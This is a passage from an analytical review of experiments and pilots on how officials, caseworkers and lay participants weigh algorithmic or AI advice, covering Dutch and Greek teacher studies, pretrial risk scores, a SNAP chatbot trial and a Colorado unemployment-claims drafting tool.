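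Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' reluctance to the scandal. They point to the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms. In that group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak support for their explanation, because a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group, and people who know about government algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

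### What "no automation bias" means in these experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias, but they tested whether people give an algorithm more weight than a human expert. That comparison would not detect people who give too much weight to both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of adjudicators would wrongly deny a certain claim without advice, and that 60% would do so when wrongly advised to deny it, whether the advice came from a program or a senior colleague. Comparing the two advisers would show no difference, but comparing either group with the unadvised adjudicators would show that the wrong advice tripled the error rate.

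Researchers still need the comparison with a human adviser to tell whether people are responding to the algorithm or would respond the same way to any number presented with confidence. That matters to an agency choosing between a program and a panel of consultants. But an agency needs to compare staff decisions with the right answers to learn whether its staff will catch the program's mistakes.

The Dutch experiments had no correct answer about which teacher should go, so the results do not show whether the roughly 80% to 90% of participants who dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation judged well. Anyone who believed the claim that the score was 95% accurate had good reason to take it seriously, but most participants gave it little weight, whoever had supplied it. They may have been sensibly cautious about a number that contradicted a colleague's written account, or they may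 have wrongly rejected good advice.

The task also made the conflict easy to see, because the score and the evaluation appeared side by side in one small table. If people defer mainly to save effort, as the maze experiments suggest, they should defer little when there is almost nothing to check. Participants also had no opportunity to make errors of omission, because they did not have to search for anything missing from the score.

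### Selective adherence in the Dutch experiments

In the last two experiments, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent. Selective adherence would mean that people follow a low score more readily when the teacher has the Moroccan surname. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

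| Participants | Source of the score | Followed it, Dutch name | Followed it, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens | Experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

With both sources combined, 12.3% of citizens (47 of 383) followed the low score against the teacher with the Moroccan name, and 8.6% (35 of 409) followed it against the teacher with the Dutch name. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. When the researchers removed participants who had misread the task, the gap shrank and was no longer significant.

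Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference in selective adherence between human and algorithmic advice, so they conclude that it occurs with both. However, nearly all of the gap in treatment between the teachers with Moroccan and Dutch names came from participants who thought experts had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, 22 of 189 (12%) followed it against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 23 of 216 (11%) against the one with the Dutch name. The experiment is too small to show that people treat the two sources differently, but it gives very little evidence of selective adherence to algorithms.

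The civil servants did the opposite, following a low score less often against the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than against the one with the Dutch name (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. They also consider whether participants wanted to appear unprejudiced, a common problem in survey experiments and perhaps a worse one here because a panel with government links had invited them. Professional training may also explain the result, but the researchers doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among experienced officials. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The civil servants differed from the citizens in occupation and age, and they answered almost a year later.

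### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, also compared human with algorithmic advice, but in a task with a correct answer. They showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the proper mark. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct and the proper mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct and the proper mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly labelled the 5 as given by a colleague or by an AI grading system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

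Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the proper one. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. That difference is about 14%, but it rises to 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' age, education and other characteristics. When the 5 was too lenient, the marks were off by an average of 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that chance could explain.

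The AI label made teachers slightly worse at correcting an unfairly low mark, but this effect was small compared with the error that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Even teachers who believed they were checking a colleague's mark removed only a little over half of a harsh error, and they removed less of a lenient one.

The wrong mark may not have caused all of that remaining error. Every teacher saw a suggested 5, so the experiment does not show what marks they would have given without it. Some may have disagreed with the checklist's strict arithmetic, for example because they give credit for effort or a difficult home life. Several wrote in their comments that such things affect their marking.

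Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from one of the researchers' universities, highlights which teachers deferred most. The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, and an effect close to zero among the others. The paper is more careful, noting that the estimates for some of these groups overlap. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another does not establish that the groups differ.

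The researchers' explanation is also uncertain. They attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI grader as capable and responsible for its decisions. But the teachers rated these qualities after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the human grader as more capable than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was capable.

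It is unclear why the label mattered here but not among the Dutch citizens. Harshness alone does not explain the difference, because the low score in the Dutch experiments was harsh too. One possibility is that a mark can move by a fraction of the scale, while a Dutch participant could only choose which teacher to drop. An influence of 0.3 points out of ten might never change that choice. The Greek participants were also doing part of their own job, unlike the Dutch civil servants.

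### Early experiments with risk scores

Three early experiments compared people who saw a risk score with people who saw a different score or none. All three recruited lay people online, mainly because judges are hard to recruit. Their results are best read as hypotheses about what officials might do.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial if released. About half of the participants also saw the estimate of a risk model that the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes.

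They scored each estimate with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or faced a new arrest and 0 otherwise:

Score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

Under the scoring rule, an estimate of 30% earns a score of 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if not. The rule rewards people for stating their true estimate, and the researchers paid a bonus based on the score. They also counted false positives, defendants who stayed out of trouble despite a high risk estimate.

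| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the model | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the model's estimates improved people's own, but they still did worse than the model alone. They gained about 59% of the improvement they could have had by copying it, and fewer than a quarter of them outscored it on their 25 cases.

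The task was hard, and these scores are all close together and unimpressive. About 30% of defendants in the source data missed court or were arrested again. If the same was true of the defendants in the experiment, a person who answered "30%" every time would have averaged about 0.79, roughly the same as the people who had the model and only a little worse than the model itself.

Green and Chen also measured how strongly the model influenced people. Suppose people without the model put a defendant's risk at 40% on average, the model's estimate is 20%, and people who see it answer 28%. Their answer is 12 of the 20 points closer to the model's estimate, so the influence is 0.6. The average influence they measured was 0.61, so people gave the model somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

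When the model's estimate was lower than people's own, it influenced them about equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, Green and Chen found that its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). The model raised people's average risk estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That gap was not significant when they compared averages for each defendant, but it was when they treated every estimate separately.

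People also went above the model's estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%). A further analysis attributed the difference to features such as earlier arrests and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants, and found no separate effect of race. The model had already counted those features, so people who raised the estimate because of them were counting the same evidence twice, another case of correlation neglect.

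Participants could not tell how well they or the model were doing. Those who were more confident in their estimates did slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy had no detectable connection with its accuracy on their cases. Twenty-five cases are few for judging a model of this kind, so the failure may be due as much to the task as to the people. A hearing officer who sees hundreds of scores but seldom learns what happened afterwards is not clearly in a better position to judge.

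Later in 2019, Green and Chen repeated the exercise with both pretrial release and loan applications in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, testing several ways of presenting the model. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate. But people did not judge the model's accuracy well or rely on it more when it was performing better in any version, and they continued to use its advice in biased ways. The problems were therefore not limited to criminal cases or to one way of presenting the model.

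Another two-part experiment on Mechanical Turk used real COMPAS scores for 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. In the first part, 225 participants predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Those who saw only a profile were right 54.2% of the time, and those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time. A written warning about the score's possible racial bias did not significantly change accuracy either.

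A follow-up experiment with the same 40 profiles indicated that the scores did influence participants. The researchers lowered each score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within the limits of the scale. Participants then scored each defendant themselves, and their scores averaged 3.88 in the group that saw the lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw the raised ones. The researchers estimated that people's answers had moved by about 57% of the distance between the two displayed scores.

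The researchers describe this as anchoring, but the experiment does not distinguish anchoring from ordinary use of advice. In classic demonstrations of anchoring, the number that sways people is plainly irrelevant. The psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, for example, had legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a made-up case. Those who rolled a low number gave an average of five months, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. A COMPAS score is supposed to be relevant, and participants could not have known that anyone had altered it, so moving towards it could have been reasonable.

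The altered scores show how much a faulty score could affect a decision. If a tool rated a whole group three points too high, people would probably assess that group higher even with the full profiles in front of them. Unchanged accuracy is also poor evidence that a score has no influence, because people may follow it when it is wrong as well as when it is right.

### The combined evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It tested for complementarity by comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss. According to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, combinations were most promising where people alone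 outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

The average loss does not mean that AI advice made people's decisions worse. Green and Chen's participants did better with the model than without it, but would count as a loss in this comparison because the model alone did better still. The average loss matters most to an agency that could lawfully let the tool decide alone. Where the law requires an official to decide, the gain over unaided accuracy is more useful.

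The cut-off date is another limit, because few experiments published by June 2023 can have tested the language models that now draft text for officials. The pooled experiments also cover many kinds of task and participant, so their average is not an estimate for caseworkers specifically.

Experienced professionals can also fail to benefit from algorithmic advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas extra information about the context of the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's findings as independent of their own.

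### What an invented case leaves out

Participants in these experiments had no caseload. The Dutch and Greek participants each made a single decision, and all participants saw advice that conflicted with the evidence in front of them. In an office, an adjudicator might see a tool give correct advice for weeks before it makes a mistake, and by then may have stopped checking its advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well, a change that a one-off experiment cannot detect.

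Researchers can simulate time pressure, but only crudely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. A ten-second countdown did not change that rate, but it made the experts rely more heavily on the AI, and their estimates in those cases were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled an expert who had been correct. A countdown also differs from a backlog, which an official can reduce by spending less time on every file.

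The participants also received the evidence already collected, in a table with two entries per teacher, so they did not have to search for it. In a real case, the document that contradicts the tool might be near the end of forty pages of payslips and letters, and whether an official finds it depends on how long they search. These experiments therefore mostly show how people weigh conflicting evidence they have already seen, with little indication of whether they would have found it.

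The decisions were simulated, so no teacher lost a job and no defendant went to jail. The Greek researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and Green and Chen paid a bonus of up to $2 for accurate predictions in their first experiment. A judge may follow a recommendation to avoid blame, but participants had no such reason to defer because nobody would blame them.

A caseworker who expects an appeal may read the file more closely, or may keep to the tool's recommendation because it is easier to defend.

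## Trials of generative AI with benefits caseworkers and adjudicators

Two trials published in March 2026 tested generative AI with benefits caseworkers and adjudicators. In Los Angeles, nonprofit caseworkers answered questions about food-assistance rules while seeing a chatbot's suggestions. In Colorado, state adjudicators used a tool that drafted follow-up questions for past unemployment claims. Neither trial affected clients' benefits.

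### Chatbot suggestions on food-assistance rules

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) helps low-income American households buy food. Its rules depend on small details about the household. In California, for instance, a client over 60 who receives Social Security can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client who is not disabled cannot.

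Many applicants get help from nonprofit caseworkers, who advise them on whether to apply and help with the application but do not decide claims. These caseworkers often cover a dozen or more programs, so they find it hard to become expert in any one. A caseworker who gets the travel rule wrong may cost a client part of a benefit or discourage the client from applying.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers between May and July 2025. They had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions without Google, a chatbot or other outside help. To write the questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to turn common agency errors from federal audits of SNAP cases into realistic scenarios. Professional SNAP auditors then revised the questions, and at least two confirmed each answer.

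The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without suggestions. The other 94 saw one suggested answer from a simulated chatbot with every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions beforehand, which let them control how many were wrong. Between none and 21 of the 45 suggestions were wrong, which put the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels from 53% to 100%. The wrong suggestions were mistakes that language models had made, and SNAP experts helped choose the most plausible one for each question.

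| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Chatbot's average accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | – | 49% | – |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 63% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 87% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 98% | 76% | 27 points |

Guessing would have scored 20% to 25%, so the caseworkers knew a good deal without help, but far from enough to advise clients reliably on questions this hard. Suggestions raised their accuracy by 21 points on average, and even the worst chatbots helped. In all three bands, though, caseworkers with suggestions scored lower than the chatbot would have scored alone. The typical caseworker took about as long per question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

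The researchers also varied the client's age or sex on most questions in ways that did not change the right answer. These changes made no significant difference to accuracy, with or without suggestions.

### When the suggestion was wrong

For 35 of the 89 questions used in the trial, some caseworkers saw a correct suggestion and others saw an incorrect one. These questions were harder than the rest, and caseworkers without suggestions answered 38% of them correctly. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it to about 20%.

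The break-even formula introduced earlier gives:

Break-even = loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 18 ÷ (35 + 18) = 34%

So on these questions, a chatbot that was right only a little more than a third of the time would not have hurt the caseworkers' performance on average. The paper's appendix gives a slightly larger estimate of the loss, 19.5 points, which moves the break-even point to 36%.

The break-even point is low because the caseworkers were right only 38% of the time without advice. Wrong suggestions could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 38 points, while right ones could raise it by up to 62. If caseworkers adopt right and wrong suggestions equally readily, the break-even point equals their unaided accuracy. For example, caseworkers who adopt half of all suggestions would gain 31 points if every suggestion were right and lose 19 if every one were wrong, so they would break even when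 19 ÷ (31 + 19), or 38%, of the suggestions were right.

The caseworkers were nearly as likely to be swayed by a wrong suggestion as by a right one. They gained 35 of the 62 points available from right suggestions (56%) and lost 18 of the 38 points at risk from wrong ones (47%).

The balance of gains and losses is very different on easy questions. Gosciak and colleagues sorted questions by how well the unaided group did, and at least 75% of that group's answers to the easy ones were right. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on those questions by about two-thirds, while a right suggestion could add little because most people already knew the answer. The gains and losses in this table are the paper's regression estimates for the 35 questions, and the last column applies the formula to them.

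| Difficulty | Questions | Gain from a right suggestion | Loss from a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 10 points | 45 points | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 25 points | 31 points | 55% |
| Hard | 20 | 45 points | 9 points | 16% |

The figure for easy questions is rough because it comes from only four questions, and the 10-point gain could be due to chance. The same calculation with the estimates for all 89 questions gives about 90% for easy questions and almost the same figures for the others.

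An organisation that relied on the overall figure of 34% could therefore buy a mediocre chatbot and cause its staff to make errors on questions they now answer correctly. The chatbot that inspired the trial answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which is close to the threshold for easy questions. Its accuracy on easy questions may be higher than 85%, since the language models produced few plausible errors on them.

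The break-even point is also likely to be higher at work than in the trial. The researchers made the test difficult on purpose, and caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. The trial did not allow caseworkers to use Google, but more than 60% said they used it at least once a day to answer clients' questions. If caseworkers are right more than 49% of the time at work, a chatbot has to be more accurate to help them there than in the trial.

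### Telling a good chatbot from a bad one

After the test, caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been right. Their estimates averaged 76% and were almost unrelated to the actual accuracy of the chatbot they had used (correlation 0.04).

That correlation alone may exaggerate the problem, because more than half of the 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot that made no more than two mistakes. When most chatbots are nearly the same, even good judges of quality will produce a low correlation. But the caseworkers' behaviour also indicates that they had difficulty judging quality. They agreed with good and bad chatbots at similar rates, and their agreement did not change significantly as the test went on. Caseworkers who had accepted more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one, so agreeing seems to have been more a habit of the caseworker than a response to the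 chatbot.

Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate also scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for its actual accuracy. Nearly all of the chatbots were more accurate than an unaided caseworker, so trusting them more would tend to raise a caseworker's score. This probably explains the result, rather than better judgment of the chatbot's accuracy. Years of experience made little difference.

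A group of people who are equally willing to agree with any chatbot, however accurate, can show both automation bias and its opposite. They agree too often with a chatbot that is wrong on easy questions and too rarely with one that is always right.

### The levelling-off at high accuracy

Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' accuracy matched the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then fell below it, with the widest gap above 90%. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, up from 22% without suggestions, though copying the chatbot would have given them 100%.

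The researchers think the gains levelled off because of a lack of trust. Carelessness is another possible cause, because 37% of participants failed a mid-test check that required close reading of the instructions. But the gains also levelled off among those who passed, at 25.7 points with the middle band of chatbots and 26.1 points with the best.

I am less sure that the curve plateaus, because the gap may instead widen steadily. A straight line fits the scores about as well as the three bands do, and on that line each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.57 points to the caseworkers' score. Only 17 caseworkers saw chatbots that were between 80% and 93% accurate, so the shape of the curve in that range is uncertain.

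Improving a chatbot from 87% to 98% accuracy would raise caseworkers' scores by about three points going by the three bands, or about six going by the straight line. That difference would matter to a buyer, but the trial is too small to rule out either figure.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that as chatbots improve, unused good suggestions will be a much larger problem than bad suggestions. That is probably right for average accuracy, since a chatbot that makes one mistake in 50 can lower it only slightly, while a caseworker who ignores a third of the chatbot's answers misses much of the possible improvement. But wrong suggestions do the most harm to clients with routine questions, whom the caseworker would otherwise have advised correctly.

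The trial also made the chatbot easier to use than a real one. The caseworkers did not have to phrase a question, and experts had selected the most helpful correct answers. When the researchers asked the real chatbot 89 of the questions in open-ended form, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76%, often because it focused on irrelevant details.

### The chatbot in daily use

Nava, a company that builds technology for public programs, built the real chatbot. It answers from approved sources, links to them, and is supposed to flag questions outside its scope. The trial's suggestions had no links, so caseworkers had less to check them against than users of the real tool.

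Nava tried the chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that about 65% of them used it, submitting an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites that dealt with clients quickly than at those that managed cases over a long period. The heaviest users worked where managers and colleagues encouraged it. The trial found some signs that the tool made the work less taxing, but too few people took part, and too few answered the final survey, to be sure.

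Their main finding is that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%. This improvement probably wasn't observed in the pilot, because the evaluation measured accuracy only in the trial with 125 caseworkers. The figure also appears to be a relative increase, since a rise of 21 points from 49% is a 44% improvement. A reader could easily mistake it for a rise of 40 points.

Such results can also be stated with more certainty when others repeat them. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a library entry on the full report, presents lower learning costs for caseworkers as something the tool achieved, whereas Chen and colleagues call the evidence promising but inconclusive.

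Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons for the low use, based on interviews during the pilot. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, worried that the rules might be out of date, or preferred the official websites. Those who used it liked the speed and the visible sources, and some used it to double-check steps before advising a client.

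Caseworkers in the trial received a suggestion with every question, whether or not they wanted one, while those in the pilot chose when to ask. If caseworkers ask mainly when they are unsure, a wrong answer will seldom replace a right one, and the large losses in accuracy on easy questions should be rarer. But caseworkers who are confidently mistaken will not ask. The pilot did not establish how often either happened.

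### How an adjudicator decides an unemployment claim

An unemployment claim begins with the worker's account of how the job ended. The state agency notifies the former employer, which can give its own account and dispute the claim, for example by alleging that it fired the worker for cause. An adjudicator then applies state and federal law to decide mainly whether the worker earned enough money during the relevant period and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own.

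Some claims need almost no investigation, such as those that follow a layoff the employer does not dispute. When the worker's and employer's accounts conflict or leave something out, the adjudicator sends written questions to one or both. The answers may raise new questions. This stage, called fact-finding, can take weeks. The losing side can appeal, which leads to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Quality-assurance staff also review a random sample of decisions every quarter.

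A worker who quit might mention staffing and safety concerns in passing, and depending on the details, those concerns might be a good legal reason for leaving. An adjudicator who does not ask about them will decide the claim on a file that looks complete but lacks the fact that should have settled it. A tool that helps with fact-finding could prevent such errors of omission, but it could also cause them if adjudicators stop looking for issues it has not raised.

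### A tool that drafts questions

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts questions for adjudicators. The team had watched adjudicators at work and found that many kept personal collections of questions, which they copied into each case and edited. They built the tool with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department to replace some of that work. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from the topics and can add instructions. A second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

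The tool does not recommend a decision. It runs on small, openly available models, which the researchers trained on past claims inside the state's secure systems because claimants' data could not leave those systems. A larger commercial model might perform better, but an agency with the same privacy rules might not be able to use it.

Eight adjudicators in the trial worked through a sample of 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Each handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 sets of questions, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted and did not finish.

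Having the same adjudicators work with and without the tool was sensible, because they vary so much in how they work that comparing separate groups would have needed far more people than the agency could spare.

Six reviewers from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared the drafts in pairs. For each pair, they read the original claim and chose the better set of questions to send, without knowing who or what had written either set. The pairs also included questions that the tool had written alone and questions that the agency had sent when it first handled the claim. The reviewers made 1,598 comparisons in all.

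| Comparison | Number | Reviewers' preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference | 0.37 |
| Tool alone or questions originally sent | 90 | Tool 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone or questions originally sent | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with tool or tool alone | 202 | Strongly for the adjudicator with the tool | below 0.001 |

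The generative AI tool did not detectably improve the quality of the adjudicators' questions or save them time. Drafting took four seconds less on average with the tool, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complex claims adjudicators spent as much time editing the draft as they saved in writing it.

When adjudicators followed up on a claim, the tool raised the average number of questions they asked from 3.8 to 4.3. They followed up on 87% of claims with or without it.

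### Three explanations for the missing benefit

The tool alone tended to outperform the agency's original questions, but it did not improve the adjudicators' work in the trial. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been more expert than the average person who handled the original claims. Conditions may have been better in the trial, which had no backlog and gathered the relevant facts on one screen. Or taking part may have made the adjudicators more careful, an example of the Hawthorne effect.

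The adjudicators in the trial did better than usual even without the tool. Reviewers preferred their unaided questions to the original ones by 56% to 26%. All three explanations would account for this, but they have different implications for a working office. If the trial attracted unusually skilled people, the tool might still help ordinary staff. If the lack of time pressure made the difference, the tool might help during a surge of claims. If the gain came from the layout of the screen, an agency could get it without any AI.

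The trial cannot separate these possibilities, and Magesh and colleagues do not claim that it can. They still infer that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions and would probably improve quality in practice. I think that is too strong. In the same trial, reviewers preferred questions written by unaided adjudicators to questions written by the tool alone. The tool's advantage over the original questions is also less certain than Magesh and colleagues suggest in their summary, where they describe it as significant. With 90 comparisons, the p-value was 0.1.

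The questions in this trial never went to a worker or employer, so the trial could not show whether better drafts led to fewer rounds of questions, faster payments or more accurate decisions. Magesh and colleagues list several of these outcomes for future research. A better test would give the tool to a random half of staff during ordinary work, with the usual backlog, and compare them with the other half.

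### The two adjudicators who gained

Two adjudicators appeared to be an exception to the average result. They said afterwards that the tool often helped them identify topics they would otherwise have missed. With the tool, they asked 1.1 more questions on average, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Their unaided questions had been clearly worse than those of the other adjudicators, but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

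If this effect is real, it is important, because whether a person receives benefits should not depend on which adjudicator handles the file. A tool that raises the weakest work towards the average would make decisions more consistent even if it did not improve the best work. Magesh and colleagues think the tool is most suitable in conditions such as rapid hiring and heavy caseloads, where the quality of work is also likely to vary most.

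But the 96 comparisons all used drafts by the same two adjudicators, so they are good evidence about those two and very weak evidence about adjudicators in general. The researchers also grouped the adjudicators by answers they gave after using the tool, so it is not surprising that those who reported the most help had benefited the most. Some of the gain could also be luck. If these two happened to write poor questions during their unaided weeks, they would seem to improve when they returned to their usual standard.

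Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced adjudicators, but they grouped participants by how helpful each found the tool rather than by length of service. A trial with new recruits would test the idea directly.

The small sample also limits the main result. The agency chose the eight adjudicators partly for their interest and availability, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest average benefit or harm. It is good evidence against the large time savings the researchers had expected, at least for similar adjudicators under these conditions.

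### Did the adjudicators defer to the drafts?

Magesh and colleagues looked for automation bias and algorithm aversion in how the adjudicators edited the drafts, and found little evidence of either. The adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged 22% of the time, discarded it almost entirely about 1% of the time, and edited it in most cases. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the tool's drafts.

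This does not establish that adjudicators caught what the tool had missed. An adjudicator can edit four suggested questions and never notice that a fifth was needed. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have needed to use claims with known gaps, such as a draft that ignored a safety complaint, and count how often adjudicators with and without the tool asked about what was missing. The researchers in the Los Angeles trial made a comparison of this kind. They deliberately included wrong suggestions and found substantial deference to them.

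The two tasks also differ in a way that could affect deference. A caseworker who accepts a suggested answer has finished the question, but an adjudicator who accepts draft questions still has to read the replies and decide the claim. The adjudicator could notice a gap at that stage, though filling it would take another round of questions and perhaps a few more weeks of waiting for the worker.

### What users thought of the tools

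All eight adjudicators in Colorado called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly if they had it, and two said they would use it sometimes. Five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. Four thought it saved them time, although the recorded saving was four seconds. A survey of users, or a comparison of the tool's output with old files, would have given an agency good reason to adopt it. Only the comparison with adjudicators working without the tool, on the same claims and in the same setting, showed no average benefit.

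Caseworkers in Los Angeles also liked the suggestions, with about 76% of those who saw them finding them very or extremely helpful. The suggestions did improve accuracy in their case, but the caseworkers' approval would have been weak evidence of that improvement, because their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy bore little relation to its actual accuracy.

Opinions in the Los Angeles pilot were more divided. The chatbot's Net Promoter Score, the share of users who would recommend a product minus the share who would not, was 11. Since 40% of respondents would have recommended it, about 29% would not have. They had used the chatbot with real clients for weeks and had other ways to find answers.

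Ratings are still useful for predicting whether staff will open a tool at all, and getting them to do so was a separate problem in the pilot. To measure accuracy and speed, an agency needs timed work and blind review, which take a lot of staff time. Colorado had to release adjudicators and quality reviewers for the trial during a claims backlog, which limited how many people it could spare.

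## Hearing officers and algorithmic advice

Hearing officers listen to the people in a dispute and must explain their decisions in writing, and both duties might make bad advice easier to resist. Researchers have hardly tested this, so much of the evidence comes from agencies' accounts of their own tools.

### How a hearing works

In the United States, a state office first decides whether an applicant for Social Security disability benefits is too disabled to work. An applicant who is denied can ask the office to reconsider and, if denied again, can request a hearing before an administrative law judge. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of these judges at about 1,500, in 162 offices.

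The judge begins with a file of medical records, work history and earlier decisions, but decides the claim afresh. The claimant can appear in person and add evidence that the state office never saw, and the judge sometimes calls medical or job experts. Other agencies' procedures vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* explains that parties to a formal federal hearing may cross-examine witnesses and that the adjudicator must issue findings and conclusions, while the rules for informal hearings depend on the programme.

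The judge in a disability case answers up to five questions in a fixed order. The first three are whether the claimant is still doing substantial paid work, whether the impairment is severe, and whether it meets or equals one on an official list. If the list does not settle the claim, the judge asks whether the claimant could do their past work and, if not, any other work. The judge has traditionally sent instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision and returns it for the judge to check. A claimant who loses can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, which may refuse review, issue its own decision, or send the case back to a judge (a remand). After that, the claimant can sue in federal court.

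An algorithm can advise a hearing officer at three points in a case. It can add a score to the file before the hearing, as COMPAS did in Glenn Rodríguez's parole case. It can draft the ruling after the testimony, before the officer has written any reasons. It can also flag possible errors once someone has drafted the decision.

Risk scores are most familiar in parole. According to *The Future of Parole in America* (2017), most paroling authorities have adopted guidelines or risk tools, which are only advisory. The National Institute of Corrections points out that a risk tool's results apply to groups of similar people, whereas a parole board has to decide about one person.

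The scores are also only moderately good at ranking people by risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice in criminal justice, cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools. That review measured how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to one who does not. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

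### Experiments on hearing officers

No published experiment appears to have measured whether algorithmic advice makes hearing officers' decisions more accurate, or whether training helps them use it.

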